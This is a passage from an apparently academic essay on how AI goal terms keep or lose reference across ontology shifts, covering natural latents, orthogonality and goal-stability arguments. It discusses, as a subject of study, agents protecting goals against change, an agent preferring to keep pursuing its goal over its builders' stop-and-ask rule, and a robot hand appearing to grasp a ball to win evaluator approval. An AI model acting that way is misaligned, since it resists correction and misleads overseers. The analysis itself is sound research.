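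One objection is that the inside of a system may not reveal what the system is for. A thermostat's metal spring bends in the same way whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. A neo-descriptivist can reply that a thermostat does no causal reasoning, so its states never referred to the room. The objection is more serious if a network reasons well about causes and somebody later connects its outputs to different machinery.

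Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, also looks inside the system but requires success at a task. Researchers have found that some language models arrange color words much as people arrange the colors themselves. Williams warns that such correspondences are too easy to find to count as representation unless the system exploits them in a way that explains its success. A rat may do this when it plans a route using the connections between brain cells that correspond to places. Retraining on a new task could therefore change what an unchanged structure represents, because the system might begin to exploit a different correspondence.

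### Natural candidates as magnets

When several candidates fit a term equally well, Lewis proposed choosing the most natural one. Philosophers now call this reference magnetism. For example, "gold" refers to the element rather than to the class of things that are either gold or fool's gold. Cappelen and Dever similarly consider anchoring SmartCredit to the simplest property that scores well.

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that naturalness helps to determine reference. On the strong version, it does so regardless of what speakers believe. On the weak version, it does so only because speakers take words such as "gold" to name something natural. Chalmers prefers the weak version. If naturalness could override the judgments of well-informed speakers, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would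 be wrong about where Europe ends.

The strong version would make an agent's goal terms fairly stable. Small changes in training would not change a term's referent until the fit became so poor that another natural candidate replaced it. But Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, reports objections that nobody has adequately defined naturalness and that magnetism does not explain how language changes. Kawczyński thinks Millikan's theory gives better grounds for choosing between rival accounts of reference. An agent would also have to judge naturalness by its current world model, so an ontology shift could change its opinion about what "diamond" refers to even if the true referent had stayed the same.

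The most natural referent may also be one the programmers didn't want. Atoms with six protons form a more natural class than carbon-12 and carbon-13 alone, so under strong magnetism "carbon" would probably include carbon-14 even if the programmers needed to exclude it. Weak magnetism could exclude it, but only if the programmers had meant something narrower than the natural kind, which they could not have done if they had never heard of isotopes.

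### Contents that people do not share

Philosophers developed most of these accounts by thinking about people and other animals. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that machines may have contents that no human language can express, and that unfamiliar kinds of facts may determine those contents. They point out that human names refer through causal chains partly because people care about a name's history and accept correction from experts. If people had done neither, other facts would have determined what their names referred to.

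One of Cappelen and Dever's examples is a system that searches huge amounts of data to find out why lifespans are falling in some community. It finds a factor that connects certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure weather system. People may have no word for this factor, and it may not fit categories such as "disease" or "violence". They compare the case to Kuhn's view of "mass", on which physicists before Einstein may have been unable to express what the word later meant. They also suggest that the content of "snow is white", as produced by the language model GPT-3, might come partly from the algorithms of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text.

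If any fact could determine content, somebody could claim that the quartz crystals in a pet rock make it mean that snow is falling. Cappelen and Dever reply that a proposed basis for content has to help explain what contents are for, such as making sense of a system's behavior and assessing how well it performs. This restriction is sensible, but their suggestion about Common Crawl doesn't yet meet it, because they don't show how the archive's algorithms would help explain or assess GPT-3's behavior.

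Alien contents would make it hard to give an agent even a simple order. If it has no concept of harm, nobody can tell it in its own terms not to harm people. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one of the agent's concepts whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. People could also adopt a word for something that only the machine can detect. Suppose a red light on the machine flashes in the presence of an unknown property, which people call "gloobish". If "gloobish" means "whatever makes the light flash", retraining the machine can change what the word applies to. If people use the light only to fix the referent, the word should still refer to the original property after retraining. An agent ordered to reduce gloobish would then keep its target, but the light might no longer help the agent find it.

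## A mathematical condition for concepts that survive a change of model, 2025 to 2026

Builders would have less reason to fear alien concepts if they knew that every later model must contain something corresponding to the goal term. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a condition that guarantees this, provided that the old and new models make the same predictions about certain observations. An agent can check the condition before an ontology shift, without knowing what the next model will be like, because it concerns probabilities in the old model.

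### Two models with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two parts of a room. Both give the same probability to every combination of values:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

The models may differ about everything else, including the hidden (latent) variable each uses to explain the relation between X₁ and X₂. The question is when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can work out hers. In an ontology shift, Alice is the agent with its old model and Bob is the same agent with the new one.

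The answer depends on two properties. A variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent of each other given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ).

If a die may be loaded, for example, the first roll is evidence about the second, but only because it is evidence about the loading. Someone who knew exactly how the die was loaded would learn nothing about the second roll from the first.

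A variable is redundant if either observation alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A bicycle's color is redundant across small patches of a photograph if every patch shows some of the paint, because any one patch is enough to identify the color. The loading of a die is not redundant across two single rolls, because one roll gives little evidence of it, but it is nearly redundant across two batches of 500 rolls. A natural latent is a variable that is redundant across the parts of a system and also makes those parts independent of one another once its value is known.

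### Why a rival model must contain the old variable

The central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose that Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant. Given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

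If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, and Bob's variable mediates by assumption, so hers is a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable whatever model he has. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable if he thought that one part of the room directly produces the state of the other. Since X₁ trivially mediates, Alice's variable must be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so her variable must be computable from X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

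The converse assumes that Alice's variable mediates as well. Without this assumption, as a reader noted in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, her variable could be a constant, which any model can compute. But the first theorem is enough for a goal term, so the term only needs to be redundant, as long as the new model's variables mediate.

A new theory may fail to meet that last requirement. In quantum mechanics, measurements on two entangled particles can remain correlated even given the complete state of the pair, so the state does not mediate between the measurements.

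### Temperature in separate chunks of gas

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where X₁ and X₂ are the microscopic states of two chunks some distance apart. Temperature is very nearly redundant because it can be estimated from either chunk alone. In a cubic millimeter of helium at room temperature and normal pressure, the average kinetic energy of the atoms gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. With only ten atoms, the typical error would be about a quarter of the absolute temperature. Temperature also very nearly mediates between the chunks, because the atoms' motion is chaotic and so the details of one chunk give no information about the details of a distant one beyond their shared temperature.

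Any later theory that agrees about the two chunks, and explains what they have in common, must therefore have variables that determine the temperature.

The condition can also help choose between the two readings of "temperature" in de Blanc's example. Suppose two crystals are in contact at 10 kelvins and no heat flows between them. If the atoms of one vibrate a trillion times per second, their average kinetic energy is about 2.4 times the classical value. If the atoms of the other vibrate a tenth as fast, theirs is only 1.02 times the classical value. An agent that did not know what the first crystal was made of could learn that crystal's heat-flow temperature, but not its average kinetic energy, by examining the second, so only the heat-flow reading is redundant. If the agent already knew both frequencies, it could calculate either quantity from the other, and both readings would meet the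 condition.

### How much error the theorems allow

Exact natural latents hardly ever occur. Suppose that two sensors report whether a lamp is on, and that they disagree once in every hundred readings. Then no function of the first reading always matches a function of the second, unless both functions are constant. According to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) reports that most distributions, including all the ordinary bell-curve distributions, do not have one.

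The theorems remain useful because they also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the average uncertainty that remains about Λ′ after seeing just one of the observations. For the lamp sensors it is about 0.08 bits. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Λ. Someone who knows Λ then has at most

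ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. Anyone who knew the bias would therefore have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

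An older, looser definition lets a natural latent include random noise that no observation reveals. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) proves that whenever two observations have a natural latent in this loose sense, they also have one that an agent can read off from either observation, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. The proof is computer-checked, and Lorell produced it with the help of language models. Lorell and others soon reduced the factor from 1,771 to 96, and it cannot be lower than 1.948. Even at 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to almost a whole bit, so a goal term with a noisy definition may still lose most of its content.

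### When the new theory predicts something else

Both theorems assume that the two models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but scientific revolutions usually change predictions. The guarantee then covers only the observations whose predictions stayed the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by counterexample that nearly equal predictions do not always lead to nearly equivalent concepts.

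Suppose a cable carries a message of a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, so its natural latent is the whole message. Another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, so the two ends share no information and its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits by the usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

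A reader replied that this may be how ontology shifts work, since one short paper can lead researchers to favor one theory of the brain over another and change how they think about it. In astronomy, for example, the small excess in Mercury's motion helped persuade physicists to accept a theory with a very different account of space and time. If the reader is right, the counterexample shows a limit on what any guarantee of this kind can cover more than a defect in the mathematics. In a comment on *Natural Latents*, one of its two authors accepted that the theorems are not always robust when predictions agree only approximately, and mentioned a version based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction that does not have this weakness.

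*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a partial remedy for an agent that is undecided between several models. The agent can average the models' predictions, look for a natural latent of the average, and check whether the same variable remains a natural latent as the weight on each model varies. If it does, it is approximately a natural latent in each model separately. An agent could apply this test to its goal term before settling on a new theory, but the test covers only the models in the average.

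### Old scientific terms that meet the condition

Several of the terms in the historical debate come close to qualifying, at least in the conditions where their theories worked:

| Old variable | Two observations that reveal it | What determines it in the later theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of a slow body | Two separate weighings | Proper mass or relativistic mass |
| Caloric in a rigid, insulated tank | The gas now and the gas an hour later | Internal energy or entropy |
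| Richness of a metal in phlogiston | Heating in air and immersion in acid | Tendency to give up electrons, roughly |
| Strength of Vulcan's pull on Mercury | Two sets of observations of Mercury | The Sun's mass and Mercury's orbit |

The condition does not single out either of the two kinds of mass, because they differ noticeably only at speeds where Newton's and Einstein's predictions also differ.

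The caloric case resembles an example in *Natural Latents* of a process that gradually loses every trace of its starting state except for one conserved quantity. That quantity is approximately a natural latent between the early and late states. A believer in caloric would have called the conserved quantity in the tank caloric, while a modern physicist would call it energy. But for a gas at equilibrium in a fixed volume, energy and entropy determine each other, so both qualify. The theorem implies that any two natural latents of the same observations determine each other in this way. This helps to explain why "caloric" could seem to have one referent until the gas expanded.

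Phlogiston meets the condition less well. Of eight metals known to eighteenth-century chemists, six (iron, zinc, tin, lead, copper and mercury) form a calx when heated in air, and two (silver and gold) do not. Hydrochloric acid dissolves only iron, zinc, tin and, slowly, lead. For a metal chosen at random from the eight, the uncertainty about whether it forms a calx is 0.81 bits. If the metal dissolves in the acid, no uncertainty remains, but if it doesn't, one bit remains, because two of the other four metals form a calx and two do not. The acid test therefore leaves half a bit on average, so richness in phlogiston, treated as a yes-or-no property, is far from redundant.

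Vulcan shows that a variable can survive a change of model even if the thing it describes never existed. Astronomers could estimate the strength of the supposed planet's pull from one set of observations and check it against another. General relativity yields the same number without a planet. An agent could therefore translate every statement about the strength of the pull and still have no planet to land its probe on. The theorem is about the values of variables, and like structural realism, it can preserve a relation without preserving the object.

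The position of the supposed planet Vulcan would have been a better test. Galle observed Neptune within a degree of the place calculated from the motion of Uranus, but Vulcan's position never had this kind of support.

### Computing a quantity and caring about it

If the old goal assigns a utility U to each value of the old variable, the agent can evaluate its new model by U(f(Λ)), where Λ is the new model's variable and f is the function that the theorem guarantees. For this one variable, f serves as de Blanc's map. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will use f. Unless its builders had programmed it to carry the utility over, an agent might still be able to compute the room's temperature but no longer act on it.

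The builders should also have the agent store f₁, the rule for computing the old variable from the observations. Otherwise the agent would know only that some variable in the new model carries the same information as the old one. A temperature scale that rises as things get hotter carries the same information as one that falls, so an agent without f₁ could confuse the two and cool a room it was told to heat.

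Many goal terms fail the condition even before any change of theory. A reader of *Natural Latents* observed that people often care about things that typical sensor readings do not determine. The coin in the sealed box is an extreme case, since no observation reveals which side is up. A diamond maximizer has a similar problem with the total amount of diamond in the world, because examining one region does not reveal it. The maximizer could apply the condition to one stone at a time, since a stone's density and the way it bends light each indicate whether it is diamond. It could then add up the results, but only if its new model still divided the world into stones.

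The same reader suggested a more hopeful use. If a machine's variables mediate between some future observations, and what people care about is redundant across those observations, people could in principle work out its value from the machine's internal state without making the observations themselves. This would help the physician who asks about a patient's humors only if the humors were redundant across, say, the patient's pulse and complexion.

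### Translating a person's features into a machine's

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study translation between a person's concepts and a machine's when the person may be mistaken about what the machine did. In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only hovering in front, and the evaluators approved. A program with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could treat their approval as a reason to grasp the ball rather than hover in front of it.

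In their formal model, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each of the person's features is present in a course of events ξ. The person values ξ at

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ)·R_ω,

where the sum runs over the features ω and R_ω is how much the person likes each one. Another function, ε(o), lists how strongly the person believes the features are present after making an observation o. A second model, such as a machine's, has its own features and its own versions of these functions, λ̂ and ε̂.

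A linear ontology translation is a function Ψ that computes each of the person's features as a fixed weighted sum of the machine's, so that Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every possible course of events ξ. It is belief-compatible if Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) also holds for every observation o. Lang and Forré prove that if such a translation exists, the machine's model can represent every set of values and resulting feedback that the person's model can. The converse is also true if the person could have any likes and dislikes. If such a translation exists and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the machine's model, a program can recover G from that feedback without knowing the person's features.

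The restriction to weighted sums excludes some quantities that a machine has enough information to compute. If a machine's features were the total kinetic energy of a gas and the number of atoms, it could compute the temperature, but not as a weighted sum of those features, because temperature depends on their ratio.

A harder problem arises if the person is a Newtonian who cares about mass, and the machine's features are proper mass (m) and kinetic energy divided by c² (k). Relativistic mass is m + k. Proper mass and relativistic mass are both weighted sums of the features, so each gives a linear translation of "mass". Choosing the correct one requires knowing λ(ξ), the true amount of "mass" in a course of events that includes fast bodies, and Field argued that no fact settles this. The definition assumes that the person's terms already have definite referents, so it can test a proposed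 translation but cannot determine what "mass" refers to.

### Shared representations in trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts often converge in practice. They point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already picked out most of the likely referents. They also cite research showing that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, and note that engineers have successfully merged separately trained networks. But networks trained in the same period on similar data may share a mistaken concept, as Priestley and Cavendish did with phlogiston.

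Ziyin and Chuang prove a convergence result for deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add. Two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data by the usual method of small random steps, learn the same representation up to a rotation. This is surprising because most equally good solutions lack this property. They also identify at least six ways the agreement can fail.

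The rotation would matter to a goal that refers to a particular part of a network. Suppose one network stores an object's size in its first unit and its weight in its second, while another stores a mixture of the two in each unit. A goal defined by the first unit would track size in the first network and a mixture of size and weight in the second. Builders could correct for this by running both networks on the same inputs and finding the rotation, which would be a linear translation like Lang and Forré's.

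Further training can change more than the rotation. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, a similarity measure that ignores rotations fell sharply in the deeper layers after fine-tuning. Neither result involves an agent that exchanges one account of what exists for another, so they provide little evidence about ontology shifts. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of its authors also warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused about the kind of concepts it describes, and about language and intelligence in general.

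## Whether reinterpretation limits which goals an intelligent agent can keep, 2012 to 2026

Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI assume that a highly intelligent agent could keep almost any goal, however pointless or harmful. But as an agent improves its world model, it has to keep reinterpreting its goal terms. Several writers have argued that some goals, or even all of them, would not survive this reinterpretation, and a few think it would lead agents toward moral goals. That last conclusion needs premises that no theory of reference supplies.

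### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, a superintelligent agent could devote itself to calculating digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a note that the thesis concerns logical possibility, not how easily programmers could give an agent the goal they want.

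Bostrom also argued that agents would tend to protect their final goals. An agent that wants paperclips can expect more of them if it still wants them next year, so it has a reason to resist changes to that goal. It might still change its goal to win the trust of others, or drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store. In a footnote citing de Blanc, Bostrom allowed that an agent might also restate its old goal in the new terms when its ontology changes.

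The footnote treats this as translation, with the goal itself staying the same. That is reasonable if the new model has one obvious counterpart for each goal term, but "mass" has two, and protecting the goal does not determine which to use. Suppose the agent that had to maximize the mass in a box considers two successors, one that would maximize proper mass and one that would maximize relativistic mass. To protect its goal, the agent would pick the successor that would produce more "mass". Each would do better on its own reading of the word, so the old goal does not favor either, although it still rules out a successor that would empty the box.

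Other papers also criticize the argument for goal protection. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that an agent is irrational if it abandons its goal, since it can't fail at a goal it no longer has. A defender can answer that the agent still has the goal when it decides whether to abandon it. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* objects that the argument applies only to agents that already have a fixed final goal and doesn't explain how they would come to have one. One reply is that training or self-modification may make goals more stable over time, because agents with stable goals are more effective.

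### Tegmark's souls in heaven

The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argued in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's efforts to improve its world model can conflict with keeping its goal. He imagines an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal based on our present understanding of the world, such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life.

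He doesn't say what the AI would do next. On a descriptive theory of reference, "soul" refers to nothing, so the order has no target, like the order to land on Vulcan. But an agent that maximizes expected utility might carry on as before. Suppose it still gives souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and thinks that a recruiting campaign would send 1,000 of them to heaven if they do. The campaign is then worth 0.001 expected souls, while anything that makes no difference to souls is worth zero. Like the diamond maximizer that acted for the sake of unlikely universes, this agent would keep recruiting churchgoers, so a goal that refers to nothing could still lead it to do harm.

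Tegmark separately worries that an AI might come to understand its goal and reject it, much as people use contraceptives to frustrate the "goal" of their genes. That is a problem of motivation, not reference, since people who use contraceptives know what reproduction is.

He concludes that, among the goals we can now program, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy, are sure to stay well defined. He sees no reason to think any of these would be desirable. Human beings are probably not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could achieve it more fully by eliminating us.

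Tegmark seems too confident that physical quantities would stay well defined. "Mass" was a physical quantity, and relativity left the term with two candidate referents. He sets quantum effects aside when he describes a goal as an arrangement of particles, but those effects left de Blanc's temperature agent without its atoms. Physicists also have no generally accepted definition of the total energy of the universe in general relativity. A goal stated in physical quantities is sure to stay defined only if it uses the terms of the final theory of physics, which nobody has yet.

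The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined Tegmark's challenge along with three others. He found the orthogonality thesis open to criticism but called the criticisms "far from conclusive", and recommended caution about predictions that rely on it. This seems a fair assessment of the souls example, which gives good reason to think a goal can lose its object but no reason to expect intelligent agents to end up with better goals.

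### The Axionic argument that no goal is fixed

*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (December 2025) made a much broader claim. The essay is part of a series called Axionic Alignment, since renamed Axionic Agency (*Axionic Agency — Interlude III*, 2025). It imagines an agent that was given the goal of curing cancer in 1950, when, it says, medicine treated cancer as one disease. That is an exaggeration, since doctors already distinguished leukemia from lung cancer, but researchers later divided the category much further, into hundreds of kinds. If the agent could eliminate either one common kind or fifty rare ones, the original goal would not determine which to choose. The essay argues that better predictions would not help, because knowing what will happen does not settle what the goal refers to.

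David McFadzean (2025), in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, gives the formal argument, with the chatbot ChatGPT 5.2 as listed coauthor. In this model, an agent has a world model M_w, a model of itself M_s, and a goal expression G, which is a finite string of symbols. The string has no value until an interpretation operator assigns it one:

I : (G, M_w, M_s) → ℝ.

The argument then runs as follows:

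1. Two world models can predict equally well but divide the world up differently.
2. For any goal expression that is not degenerate, some pair of acceptable models gives different values of I.
3. An agent that reflects and learns can move from one such model to another.
4. Even if its predictions converge, its interpretations of G may not.

For example, an agent might alternate between two equally accurate models of a gas, one based on energy and one on entropy, and interpret "caloric" differently in each. It would predict everything correctly but keep changing its answer about whether the gas that expanded in the insulated tank had gained caloric.

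McFadzean concludes that intelligence, learning and reflection do not guarantee a fixed final goal. To keep its goal fixed, an agent also needs a privileged ontology, an external anchor for its terms, or an assumption about what stays the same when its model changes.

The model's operator I takes only the goal expression and the agent's present models as inputs, so a term's history and the programmers' purposes can affect the result only if those models include them. The companion paper, McFadzean's *Failure Theorems* (2025), restricts its result to agents without "privileged semantic anchors", which it takes to include appeals to real referents and rigid designators (Kripke's term for expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible situation). This restriction excludes the causal-historical theory from the start. If that theory is right, and samples from 1950 still anchor the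 word "cancer", that result does not apply.

The second step also seems too strong. AIXI only maximizes its reward, so any two models that predict the same rewards for every action give its options the same value. McFadzean accepts that some goals are stable, such as producing an exact pattern of bits, but calls them trivial. A goal about room temperature is less trivial, and an agent could keep that term stable by storing a rule for computing the temperature from observations. McFadzean could count the rule as added structure, but only a small amount.

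Even if every step is correct, it follows only that intelligence does not guarantee fixed goals, which could be true even if every intelligent agent happened to have one. The essay's claim that fixed goals "collapse" under intelligence is stronger.

### Empty goals, indeterminate goals and goals with a direction

Tegmark and McFadzean describe different ways for a goal to fail, and neither implies that agents will move toward any particular goal:

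| Conclusion | Example | What the argument has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The goal becomes empty | Sending souls to heaven | The term refers only to what fits a certain description, and nothing fits it |
| The goal becomes indeterminate | Maximizing mass, curing cancer | Several candidates fit, and neither the term's history, the programmers' purposes nor a stored rule selects one |
| Reinterpretation leads toward particular goals | Becoming moral | Something favors certain readings whatever goal the agent started with |

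Indeterminacy, which Field described as partial denotation, leaves an agent with several options but no reason to prefer any of them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, lists questions that the order to maximize paperclips leaves open. Do staples count, or C-clamps, clips 20 nanometers long, clips too flimsy to use, or clips in a simulated world? Do clips count if nobody can ever use them because the agent has turned all the paper and people into more clips?

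These six yes-or-no questions allow 64 readings of the order. In half of them, a clip counts only if somebody might use it, which would make the agent much less dangerous. But the order's ambiguity on this point is no reason to choose either answer. No reading requires the agent to give up paperclips and preserve ecosystems.

### What could push goals in one direction

Petersen offers probably the best argument that reinterpretation would make agents more ethical. Programmers cannot spell out a complex goal in full, so the agent has to learn it by looking for the most coherent combination of beliefs and goals. For example, an agent that believes phlebotinum does not exist cannot coherently aim to make paperclips out of it. Coherence also requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. Since software is easy to copy and modify, Petersen sees no sharp line between an agent's future selves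 and other agents that carry on its projects, or between the agent and its predecessors, including its human designers. The agent will therefore consider what its designers wanted, then what other people want, and finding a coherent policy for all these goals is close to ethical reasoning.

Petersen gives about a 30 percent chance that superintelligent agents would automatically be ethical, and excludes agents whose goals are simple enough to program in full. His appeal to the designers' wishes would help with many cases in the history of science, since the purposes of the people who introduced a term could show, for example, whether to count positrons as electrons. But an agent can use those purposes as evidence of what a word refers to without adopting them. The word "electron" goes back to George Johnstone Stoney, and nobody who uses it has to share his aims. Taking everyone else's goals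 into account is a further step, with no counterpart in any theory of reference. Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard, who objected to a related argument on the grounds that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering.

*The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), an earlier essay in the Axionic series, claims that harmful goals dissolve under reinterpretation. It argues that an agent that understands why people asked for paperclips will also understand when to stop, and that choosing a reading just because it was easier would be self-deception. This is hard to reconcile with the essay published three days later. If the facts leave several readings open, an agent that picks the easiest one is not deceiving itself. But if facts about what people intended exclude that reading, they provide the kind of human anchor that *Failure Theorems* rules out.

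Objective moral truths might also influence the direction in which goals change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains that this would require three contested claims to be true: such truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. If the third were false, an AI that cares only about winning at Go could learn that killing people violates the Ten Commandments and do it anyway. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but thinks it would be a mistake to give the combination a probability of zero. Bostrom adds that even if fully rational agents had to be moral, an agent might be excellent at planning and still lack some other part of full rationality.

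None of these three claims is about reference. If all three are true, an agent with a perfectly clear goal would give it up on learning that the goal was wrong, so moral convergence would happen without reinterpretation. If any of them is false, reinterpretation does not make up for it.

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis (2016) argues that people cope with changes of worldview because they have no single fixed set of values. Different processes in the brain respond to the change in different ways, and their results merge. Gillis suspects that any mind able to do pioneering science would have to be equally open to changes in its values. If so, a paperclip maximizer would acquire some other goal before it became powerful enough to be dangerous. Gillis suggests that minds might drift toward keeping as many options open as possible, but does not show that they would.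 Gillis also accepts that the new goal could be alien and just as dangerous.

### Physics students and former believers

Students who learn quantum mechanics go through one of the largest ontology shifts in the history of science but usually keep the same friends, tastes and ambitions. This is evidence against the view that a new account of the world generally brings new goals. Most human aims concern things like people, food and music, and any acceptable theory of physics has to allow for these.

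Losing a religion is more like what happens to Tegmark's AI. Someone who fasts and prays in order to reach heaven may see no point in doing either after they stop believing in heaven. The change is tiny in physical terms, since every atom is where it was before, but it removes what the person was aiming at. Learning quantum mechanics doesn't remove a student's friends. How much a shift disturbs an agent's goals therefore seems to depend less on the size of the shift than on whether it affects the goal terms.

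Some former believers continue to give to the poor because they have come to care about them, while others stop. Former believers also have other aims, but Tegmark's AI has none, because it valued compassion and church attendance only as means of getting souls into heaven. People's ability to carry on after losing their faith is therefore weak evidence about an agent with a single goal.

### Choosing a rule before the shift

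An agent could adopt a rule in advance for rebinding its goal terms, such as Yudkowsky's principle of rescuing the utility function. The builders of the souls agent might prefer a rule that it should stop and ask them if it ever concludes that there are no souls. But the agent would not choose that rule while it still believed in souls. If it later gives up the belief and is right, neither rule saves any souls, so its present goal gives it no reason to prefer one over the other. If it is wrong, it saves more souls by continuing to recruit than by stopping. To protect its goal, the agent would therefore choose a rule to keep recruiting, and the builders would have to impose theirs.

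One objection is that the agent must also interpret the words of the rule. McFadzean faces a similar problem, since he wants to replace fixed goals with constraints on how interpretations may change. He answers that such constraints do not need interpreting in the same way, because they limit changes of meaning without specifying an outcome to pursue. If that is right, builders could use the same kind of constraint to keep a goal term stable. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about whether to call the result a fixed goal.

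Häggström discusses a related question from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that an agent that switched was never simply a paperclip maximizer, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. One could likewise say that an agent's real goal always included its rule for rebinding. But saying so comes close to making goals fixed by definition, and Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

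### Which goals are possible and which ones last

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can also reply that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not what happens to a goal over time. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with nearly any final goal. He includes logically impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic, which an agent would pursue by trying to prove that classical logic is inconsistent. By the same reasoning, an agent could know there are no souls and still have the goal of sending them to heaven. *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* concedes that the thesis survives as a claim about abstract possibility.

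Indeterminate goals require a small change to the thesis. Armstrong sets aside the problem of how an agent's symbols connect to the world, but without some connection it isn't clear which goal the agent has. For an agent that understands relativity, "maximize mass" in Newton's sense no longer describes a single goal, because it could mean maximizing either proper mass or relativistic mass. The thesis should therefore describe an agent's possible goals in terms that have a determinate meaning in that agent's own model of the world. Those goals still include many terrible ones, so the change offers little comfort.

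Read this way, the thesis does not predict which goal an agent will end up with if it starts with one goal and keeps learning. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures the agent's goal moving along a path through the space of possible goals. The goal might be able to settle almost anywhere, at only one moral goal, at one of a limited number of goals, or nowhere. If the number is limited, builders would need to find starting goals that lead to acceptable endpoints. Indeterminate terms would make this harder, because two agents with the same written goal could take different paths after their first ontology shift.
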